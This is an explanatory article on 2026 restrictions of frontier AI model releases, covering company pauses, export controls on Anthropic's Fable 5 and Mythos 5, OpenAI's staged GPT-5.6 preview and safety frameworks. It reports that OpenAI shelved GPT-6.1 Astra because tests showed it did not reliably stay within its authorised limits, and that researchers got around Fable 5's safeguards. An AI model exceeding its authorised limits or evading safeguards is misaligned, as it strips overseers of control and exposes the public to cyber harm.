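# Voluntary and government-directed restrictions on AI model releases

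## How AI models are released and how a release can be held back

A release restriction limits who may use a new AI model or when they may start. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, sometimes restrict their own frontier models, those at or near the highest level of capability at the time, usually because of concerns about misuse. For example, a model that finds software flaws for a defender will also find them for an intruder. Most of the debate over restrictions in 2026 concerned cyber capabilities of this kind.

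On its first day in office, the Trump administration rescinded a requirement that AI companies submit safety tests to the government, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). But in June 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from accessing two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Thirteen days later, news broke that the White House had asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a few partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch.

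People now disagree about who should make these decisions. Some would leave them to developers. Others want officials to be able to order a model withdrawn, or to ask for its withdrawal and rely on the company to agree. Some want a statute to settle who can block a release, and others think models should be released broadly by default and delayed only in exceptional cases.

### From internal use to published weights

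Training a model produces a very large file of numbers called the model's weights. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model, so the stages of release differ in who can use the model and who holds the file.

At first, only the developer's own staff and software use a new model. Internal use already carries some risk, because a capable model can help build its successor. Anthropic has said it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable, with safety work exempt. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critic's newsletter, describes this rule with some scorn, because Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety work.

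The next stage is a limited preview, in which the developer opens the model to selected organisations, its trusted partners. Anthropic ran one for its Mythos model under the name Project Glasswing, and OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak. Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek summary of reporting by the American broadcaster CNBC, mentions both. In a general release, the developer then makes the model available to any customer, either in an app or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send the model questions and receive its answers. A staged release gives successively larger groups access to the model, with checks between the steps.

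In all of these stages the weights stay on computers that the developer or its cloud provider controls, so the developer can reverse a release. Anthropic did so in June, when it cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on its website, its API and partner platforms such as Amazon's cloud, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). The reversal is never quite complete, because customers keep whatever the model has already written for them, including any software flaws it found, and rivals keep any answers they collected to train their own models.

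Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, the developer cannot undo the release, because the copies are on machines it does not control. Users can also retrain their copy until it no longer refuses anything.

Holding back a release is different from slowing development. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that laboratories that keep building and only delay public release do not slow the growth of capabilities. Anthropic announced both kinds of measure on 30 November, in an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The company had put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). It was also pausing the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).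 Only the second measure is a restriction on release, because the training delay took nothing away from any customer.

### Safeguards, jailbreaks and the developer's own documents

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model. Mythos 5 is the more powerful version, and Fable 5 has extra safeguards for public use. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Ghaffary and Eastland explain in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that when a user asks Fable 5 certain questions about cybersecurity or biology, a different Anthropic model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, by contrast, a larger model reviews the riskier conversations and can withhold a reply.

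A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A universal jailbreak works across many tasks, and a narrow one works on few. The difference matters for release decisions. If safeguards are the only barrier between the public and a model's full cyber skills, a universal jailbreak makes general release of the guarded version nearly equivalent to general release of the unguarded one, whereas a narrow jailbreak may expose very little. The government and Anthropic disagreed on this point when a trusted partner found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, with Anthropic disputing how severe the flaw was.

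In a safety framework, a developer sets out in advance which capabilities it would regard as dangerous and what safeguards it must have before it releases a model that reaches them. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and its highest cyber level is "Critical". OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol stayed below that level because, in tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, it found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one. The White House still asked for a limit, so a model can pass its developer's test and still worry officials. A system card is a document published with a model in which the developer reports its tests, their results and the safeguards it added. Because the developer writes the card, readers depend on the developer's choice of what to report.

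### How much compulsion

Among the mildest restrictions are those a developer imposes on itself, without a government request or order. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that on 30 September Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public "for now". The company can lift such a restriction whenever it likes.

Under a pre-release testing agreement, a developer gives a government body access to a model before launch but keeps control of the release decision. Anthropic and OpenAI have such agreements with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier company.

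A developer can legally refuse a government request for a particular limit on a release, but must obey a government order. The Commerce Department applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, using rules that keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign buyers and foreign nationals. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this an escalation in the use of export controls, and Ghaffary and Eastland report that it raised legal questions about whether such controls can regulate access to an AI model at all.

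A statutory power to block releases would also bind developers, but the legislature would have decided beforehand who may use it and on what grounds. Amodei proposed such a power on 30 November. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the plan would let regulators stop commercial release, training or internal use if they judged the risk unacceptable. In July, the Congressional Research Service still listed mandatory testing before release as something Congress might consider.

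The scale measures legal duty, which does not always match the pressure on a company. The GPT-5.6 release falls somewhere between a request and an order. OpenAI described its preview as voluntary, and a White House official later told CNBC that companies alone decide the timing and extent of their releases. Yet OpenAI had to share the names of its early customers and wait for the government's response. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that officials were approving access "customer by customer", according to a memo cited second-hand in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026). Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, describes an "informal" licensing regime. OpenAI may have known what a refusal might bring, having just watched Commerce act against Anthropic, but fear of a similar order can hardly explain all of its cooperation, because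 a source told Axios that it had been working with officials on the release since before the Anthropic order.

The withdrawal of Fable 5 resulted from both a government order and the company's own decision. The Commerce Department's directive covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the directive did not demand a general shutdown. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives compliance as the reason.

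### The government offices

Two White House offices made the GPT-5.6 request. The Office of the National Cyber Director coordinates cybersecurity policy across the government, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy advises the president on science and technology.

The Commerce Department administers the export controls, and issued and later lifted the order on Anthropic. In the OpenAI case, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke to Altman the day before the request became public. Axios reported that Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. Commerce also includes NIST, whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models by agreement with their developers.

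The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign communications intelligence and protects the government's classified networks. Under Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, its director decides which models count as covered frontier models, meaning those whose cyber capabilities pass the threshold of a classified test. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, stresses that this puts the decision with an intelligence agency and not with a civilian body like NIST. The NSA director decides in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian federal networks and helps the operators of services such as power grids and hospitals, according to the order's text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).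 Under the same text, the section on frontier models cannot be read as authorising a mandatory licence.

With many offices involved, companies have not always known which one to answer to. Gold found confusion among them in June over which agency was directing AI regulation. The White House had made the request to OpenAI, while Commerce had issued the order to Anthropic.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Britain's counterpart to CAISI, is a government body that tests frontier models but cannot block their release. Its work depends on developers' willingness to share models early, and the US government may also influence whether they do. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) relays a report that the White House wanted US systems to be secure before OpenAI and Anthropic shared new models with partners abroad.

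### The cases of 2026

Two entries in the table below need explanation. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. By early December, the commentator thezvi was already reviewing a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in *AI #197*. The last entry concerns research rather than a release. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays a New York Times story that relies on unnamed sources and that neither the agency nor the companies have confirmed. It is included because the request, if the story is accurate, would extend government requests to work that no customer has seen.

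| Date in 2026 | What the limit covered | Who took the decision | How long it lasted | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview, open only to Project Glasswing partners | Anthropic | Until June; Amodei counts the hold from February | Tech Trenches |
| 12 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce, for foreign nationals; Anthropic, for everyone else | 18 days, with some relief for Mythos 5 after 14 | Ghaffary and Eastland |
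| 26 June | GPT-5.6, in limited preview | OpenAI, at the White House's request | OpenAI expected a matter of weeks | Roytburg and Nolan |
| 25 September (date of report) | New OpenAI and Anthropic models, for British testers | White House, by request | Until US systems are secure | Reuters |
| 28 September (date of report) | GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Successor in use by early December | Wall Street Journal; thezvi |
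| 30 September | Gemini 4 Argon | Google | Open-ended | AFP |
| 30 November | General release of new advanced models | Anthropic | Until filters against misuse improve | Eadicicco; Tech Trenches |
| 3 December (date of report) | Cryptography research at OpenAI and Anthropic | NSA, by request; unconfirmed | Open-ended; later work only in a small team in contact with the NSA | Faisal |

Nearly all the cases listed were company decisions or government requests. A developer faced a legal order in only one case, and none was based on a statute written for AI releases.

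Three questions guide the comparison of these cases: what outsiders can see, what happens to competition, and who judges safety. Nobody outside Anthropic can check the dates of its pauses, as Tech Trenches complains. The government has been no more open. It finalised its review framework, the voluntary procedure under Executive Order 14409, in August, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found it still unpublished on 10 September. Holding back a release also affects competition, since a developer that waits may lose customers to one that does not, and officials who choose the early users also choose which firms get a head start. As for safety, the developer knows its model best but earns money by releasing it, and the NSA's test is classified, so others cannot easily check either verdict.

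## The view that developers should decide

People who would leave release decisions to developers argue mainly that developers know more about their models and can act faster. By the time a model is ready for release, its developer has tested it for weeks or months and holds the training records, the test results and the logs of how its own staff have used it. Outsiders have none of this unless the developer shares it. The developer can also act on the day it finds a problem, while officials may first need a law that lets them act. A developer that hosts its model keeps control of the weights, so it can admit users gradually, watch what they do and change the limits on access as it learns.

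Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, holds a blunt version of this view. In September 2026 he told AI companies to police themselves without anyone's permission and without a cartel, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a commentary hostile to Anthropic. The companies that have most often restricted their own models are more guarded about this view, partly because of how their earlier restrictions went.

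### GPT-2 in 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible English by predicting one word after another. OpenAI had trained it in four sizes, measured in parameters, the adjustable values that make up a model's weights. At first it published only the smallest, with 124 million parameters. The 355-million version followed in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version on 5 November, almost nine months after the announcement.

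OpenAI explained in *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019) that it withheld the full model because it feared people would use it to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam, phishing messages and abusive posts. It also wanted to give researchers time to discuss when a laboratory should publish a model. The company admitted that it was not sure the decision was right.

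Between releases, OpenAI collected evidence, partly by giving the larger versions to outside research groups. Irene Solaiman and colleagues published the results in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). In a Cornell University survey, readers gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version, which was already public. Withholding the full model was therefore providing little protection. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies found they could retrain GPT-2 to write extremist propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's output, which the company thought too low to rely on alone. OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse by the time it released the full model.

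Many researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger. Anima Anandkumar, who then directed machine learning research at the chip maker Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing reproducible science. In August two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy of the full model, more than two months before OpenAI released the original. They estimated that the computing cost about $50,000.

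The lack of misuse does not show who was right, because it is consistent with both a harmless model and a useful delay. But OpenAI did learn things between February and November that were relevant to its decision, and it could restrict the release without waiting for a law. The restriction was weaker than it looked, because anyone with modest funds could repeat the work, and OpenAI could not have withdrawn the published weights of any of the four versions if evidence of harm had emerged. Developers of hosted models in 2026 can more easily withdraw a model, and they are months ahead of rivals who might repeat their work.

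### Release decisions written down in advance

OpenAI decided each step of the GPT-2 release as it went along. The large developers have since written safety frameworks, which are meant to set the main conditions for release before a developer is considering a particular model and the money it might earn.

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. The revised version tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cyber capabilities, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier to follow, and "Critical" if it could create new ones. Severe harm here means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model at the Critical cyber level could, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on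 them without human help.

OpenAI may release a model at the High level only once it has safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. A model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development, since it could do damage before release. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides. The company therefore judges for itself both whether a model has reached one of these levels and whether the safeguards are good enough.

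Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dates from September 2023. It originally sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modeled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Each level required safeguards against misuse and theft of the weights. Anthropic promised to pause if its models' capabilities grew faster than it could put those safeguards in place.

Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on publication. Anthropic now issues Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out the safeguards it plans to build, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models.

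A reasonable argument for the change is that if the most careful developer stops while the others carry on, less careful ones take the lead, and the promise has made things worse. But the new condition removes the duty to pause when the race is close, which is also when a company has most reason to cut corners. Customers or officials who had relied on the 2023 promise had no way to hold Anthropic to it.

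### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Six weeks after that rewrite, on 7 April 2026, Anthropic nonetheless announced that it would not offer its model Mythos Preview to the general public. Its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), explained that in testing the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including every major operating system and web browser, and could often turn a flaw into a working attack with little human help. This skill had come from general improvements in coding and reasoning, not from specific training in hacking, so Anthropic expected other developers' models to acquire it before long. The company wanted the people who maintain important software to fix flaws before that happened.

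Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The partners were to use the model for defensive work, such as searching their own code and open-source code for flaws, and to share what they learned with the rest of the industry as far as they could. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage and promised a public report within 90 days.

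Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required it to hold the model back. This supports the case for letting developers decide, because the company saw a danger that its written rules did not cover and acted within weeks. It also means the year's most prominent restriction depended on the judgement of a few executives, who could have decided otherwise without breaking any rule.

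Anthropic chose who could use Mythos Preview but did not fully control who got access. A group on the chat service Discord got in on the first day, according to Freedom Bunker. The security of a limited preview depends on the partners and contractors who hold the passwords.

On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic loosened the limit by releasing Fable 5 to the general public while keeping the less guarded Mythos 5 for selected organisations. The Commerce Department's order interrupted this arrangement three days later, but Anthropic returned to it afterwards. When it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, only vetted organisations could use Mythos 5.2. The company had moved from withholding a model to selling one version to the public and another to a restricted group, which is the sort of adjustment that supporters of developer control have in mind.

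### OpenAI's two Astra decisions

OpenAI adopted a similar design for GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it named Astra as its first model at the Critical cyber level. In August, it had paused internal Astra work that did not meet its strengthened controls. This is roughly what a framework with duties during development should produce.

OpenAI then gave different users different versions of Astra. A limited set of organisations received the model from 3 September, and OpenAI said that paying ChatGPT users and outside software developers would follow within days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would have the full cyber capabilities. OpenAI planned wider access and less restrictive cyber safeguards for organisations in its Daybreak programme, which fall between these two groups. Astra reached the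 public despite being at the highest danger level in OpenAI's framework, because the framework allows release at any level if the safeguards are sufficient.

A different problem led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Internal tests showed that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* adds that OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns, and that the company spoke of balancing the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour.

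The worry with Mythos Preview and Astra was mostly about who would use them, which a developer can address by choosing customers carefully. A model that exceeds its instructions is a risk even with a trusted partner, so a limited preview would have solved much less, and withholding the model from everyone made more sense. This is also the strongest single case for leaving the first decision to the developer, because staff found the fault before any customer had the model, and OpenAI gave up a planned release of its leading product without being ordered to. It is harder for outsiders to judge whether OpenAI set the right standard for releasing the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

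### Gemini 4 Argon

By the time Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the administration had asked OpenAI to limit one release and had set up its review framework. Google's chief executive had signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House the day before. Given these events, it would be natural to suspect that the government had made a request of Google too.

On present evidence, Google's restriction on Argon was self-imposed. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, wrote that releasing capabilities at this level safely "requires a phased approach". AFP reports that Google was voluntarily giving the US government early access, and mentions no request to limit the release. By contrast, when OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 in June, reports mentioned a White House request from the start. Google may still have considered what officials would think, and the account of its motives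 is largely its own.

The first users of Gemini 4 Argon were cybersecurity experts in a programme called Fairwind. According to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*, Google vetted each organisation and limited access to approved teams, and partners could not resell or share that access. Google had not set a public release date at that point, although Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, described the model as "rolling out soon".

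The limit lasted 13 days. On 13 October Kavukcuoglu announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. Google's 217-page *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers the company's own assessments and testing by outside groups. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi found the report frustrating to use because it didn't explain many scores well enough for readers to interpret them. He also noted that Google could not rule out that the model had reached various thresholds in its safety assessment.

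Thirteen days may have been enough, since the Fairwind partners could report problems in that time and Google had said from the start that it would gather testers' feedback before opening Argon to more people. But Google did not commit in advance to a test that the model had to pass before the limit ended. Without such a test, it is difficult to tell whether the limit ended because it had served its purpose or was the first stage of a product launch.

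### What Anthropic announced on 30 November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, announced the company's latest restrictions, but the essay is mainly a proposal for legislation. He presents the company's measures as first steps towards following that proposal voluntarily. News reports often conflated these measures. The headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, refers to a release, but the article describes a six-week delay in training. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, applies the six weeks to a public release, although the passage he quotes from the essay gives no length for the release pause.

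Three of the measures have caused most of the confusion. The table also includes a fourth, on internal use, which received less attention.

| Measure | What Anthropic held back | Reason given | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay | The start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model | To protect the weights better and improve alignment | January, after at least six weeks; later if Anthropic is not satisfied |
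| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | Misuse classifiers were below the standard Anthropic wanted | When the classifiers improve; no date |
| Internal limit | Full use of one frontier model inside the company | To continue testing and strengthen monitoring and controls | No date given; Amodei writes of it in the past tense |
| Waiting period | Use of a new frontier model in research to make later models more capable | To slow the cycle in which AI improves AI | 14 days after the training of each such model |

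In the table, alignment means how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend. Misuse classifiers are filters that recognise harmful requests or answers. Anthropic's public models, such as Fable, depend on them.

The measures also differ in what they protect against. The release pause guards against customers who might misuse a model. The pretraining delay guards partly against thieves, since anyone who steals the weights can run the model without any filter. The 14-day wait is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which models build better versions of themselves without human guidance. It applies to each model that "advances the frontier", and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes it as experimental. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. He argues for starting with 14 days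 because even that stops a new model from immediately working on its successor, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. He also said that Anthropic might lengthen the wait.

The first two rows describe separate events. In Amodei's account, January is the planned start of training for a model that will need months of further work. Nothing in the account suggests that new models will reach the public that month. The release pause could end before or after January, depending on the classifiers.

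Amodei's explanation of the pretraining delay is unusual for a company that had dropped its pledge to pause nine months earlier. He wrote that no incident had forced the decision, and that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of security and alignment for its next generation of models than it had at the time, so it had to wait until it met that standard. Developers can evidently tighten their rules as well as relax them. Nolan reports that, along with the delay, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff from building and running models to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others. The company also says it found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

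Some observers doubted that the delay was a sacrifice. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong reader asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would now spend its computing power on the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a whistleblower would expose a fake pause announced so publicly. Neither had evidence. Freedom Bunker points out that Anthropic's share prospectus had disclosed a postponement of more than a month in late October to protect the weights. If that is accurate, the delay was a real plan well before the essay, but less new than the headlines suggested.

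Amodei is vaguer about the release pause. He says only that it began "recently" and delayed some launches, without naming the models. Fable 5.2 had gone on general release three weeks before he announced the pause. Either the pause began after that release, or it covers only models stronger than Fable 5.2, and these two possibilities would be quite different degrees of restraint.

### When a rival moves

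The main objection to developer control is that a company can drop a limit as soon as a competitor threatens to overtake it. The pressure to do so is strong. Amodei writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead.

Rivals kept releasing models during the autumn. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Anthropic itself launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay calling for a slower pace, and OpenAI announced GPT-6 Sol minutes later. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product manager, told CNBC that the company had called for "pacing, not pausing".

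The frameworks also allow developers to relax their commitments. Anthropic's condition about its lead is one example. Another is in OpenAI's 2025 framework, which says OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the overall risk has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions limit OpenAI somewhat, but it decides for itself whether it has met them.

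Cases in which a company lifted a limit on a particular model because of a rival are harder to find. Anthropic opened Fable 5 once it had added safeguards, and Google opened Argon after two weeks of outside use. Neither company cited a competitor, though a company with that motive might well not say so. The clearest retreat on competitive grounds, Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February, removed a promise about future models. The objection is therefore well supported for long-term commitments but remains a plausible suspicion for individual releases.

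Amodei's answer is what he calls the "Race to the Top", in which a company that adopts a good practice can create pressure on its rivals to copy it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then take much more interest in that practice. Customers and the press can have a similar effect. A rival's progress would then be less of a reason to abandon a limit, because the rival would be under pressure to adopt the same one.

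Developers have copied a rival's commitment at least once. In September, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within a company and have much the same access as its employees. OpenAI then made the same commitment, and the White House accord recommended similar steps to the industry. But according to thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the laboratories have not given evaluators all that the term "employee-like access" implies, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. Giving evaluators access is also a much smaller sacrifice for a company than keeping a finished product off the market, and no rival has publicly matched Anthropic's open-ended pause on general releases.

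Amodei also concedes that the method works best for the company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Thezvi argues that Anthropic's example draws others into races for both better safety practices and more powerful AI, and he thinks even the best current practices are badly inadequate. Anyone who shares that judgement will see this as a bad trade-off, but someone who thinks that powerful AI is coming regardless and that current safeguards mostly work could reasonably accept it.

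The companies also reply that their restraint has already set them back. Amodei has said that holding back the Mythos models probably lost Anthropic much of a lead of several months. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September came at a "real competitive cost". These are the companies' own estimates, but if they are even roughly right, they count against the cynical view that developers restrict only what they did not want to sell. They also make the objection more serious, because a firm that loses ground by holding back alone will find it harder to do so again.

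Both companies have therefore asked for limits that bind everyone. In June, Anthropic called for a mechanism through which leading developers and governments could slow or pause frontier development together, as Quartz reported. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* appeared on the same day as Amodei's essay. In it, OpenAI complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival laboratories followed comparable standards. It suggested industry-wide capability thresholds that a developer could pass only after demonstrating adequate safeguards.

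OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A lower score means better prediction, and OpenAI considers the measure the closest available approximation to a model's general intelligence. The company has decided to publish its own progress on perplexity even though this information is commercially sensitive. If its rivals did the same, each could see roughly how far the others had progressed and would have less reason to lift a limit out of fear alone. But perplexity does not directly measure whether a model can break into a bank or go beyond its instructions, so each company would still have to judge its own safeguards.

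Amodei does not offer to stop alone. He calls a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful systems first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Thezvi objects that Amodei does not explain how the company would discover this. Still, the two disagree less than their tone suggests about whether developers should decide. Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and he wants Congress to create a power to block releases, including Anthropic's own.

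## The view that government may order a model withdrawn

In an essay in early June 2026, before the government acted against his company, Anthropic, Amodei wrote that officials should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a frontier model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic and the officials who ordered the withdrawal of Fable 5 therefore agreed that a government may sometimes order a model withdrawn, but they disagreed about whether Fable 5 was dangerous enough and whether the government had acted fairly.

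Supporters of this power argue that most of the harm from a serious cyberattack would fall on people who never used the model, such as patients in a hospital whose computers stop working. A company has little commercial reason to take full account of that harm. It also lacks the information that intelligence agencies have. Officials may know that a foreign intelligence service is trying to exploit a particular model, but may be unable to tell the company how they know.

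The government may also need to act quickly. Regulators do not wait for people to fall ill before they recall contaminated food, and a model can do damage much faster. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless explains that the government stops the export first and settles the technical merits later. A mistaken recall deprives customers of a product for a few weeks, but a delay when the danger is real lets attackers keep whatever the model has given them. The case for acting first is weaker when the model finds software flaws, because a recall also takes it away from the people who repair them.

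Anthropic had helped make this argument itself by telling the public in April that Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release. Fable 5 was built on a model of the same class. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus as saying that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word".

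### From launch to return

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. The US government and UK AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

By Friday, officials had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around those safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had no obvious reason to want the product withdrawn. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who decided to cut off access, and that President Trump approved the decision soon afterwards. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), would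 neither confirm nor deny Jassy's role when a House committee asked him in July. He told the committee the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reported.

David Sacks, until recently the White House's adviser on AI, said the administration had first asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or pull the model, and that Anthropic had refused. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the administration had pleaded with the company for hours and turned to export controls only as "a last resort". Neither of Anthropic's two posts about the order mentions such a request. If officials made one, the case began as a government request and became an order only after the company declined.

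Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued the order in a letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) cites sources who said the company had 90 minutes to take the models down.

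Anthropic shut out everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka points out that the company does not collect its users' nationality, partly to protect their privacy. Guessing users' nationality was risky because Commerce can punish some export violations without proving that the company knew about them. The ban also covered Anthropic's foreign staff, and Rozenshtein observed that these might include some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

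Lutnick lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June he allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's own foreign staff use it again. He had determined that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list contained more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 remained banned until 30 June, when Lutnick lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

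Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, although it had fewer safeguards. The government knew who would be using Mythos 5, whereas Fable 5 relied on its safeguards to keep strangers from using the same underlying capabilities. The Amazon researchers had got around those safeguards.

### Whether using a model is an export

Congress set out the present system of export controls in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and BIS runs it through the Export Administration Regulations. Under these rules, an export can happen without anything crossing a border. If an American company shows controlled technology to an Indian engineer in its California office, the law treats this as an export to India, known as a deemed export. The rule does not apply to permanent residents of the United States.

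Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Such letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. Commerce has used them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Nobody had previously used one to bar every foreign national in the world from a product.

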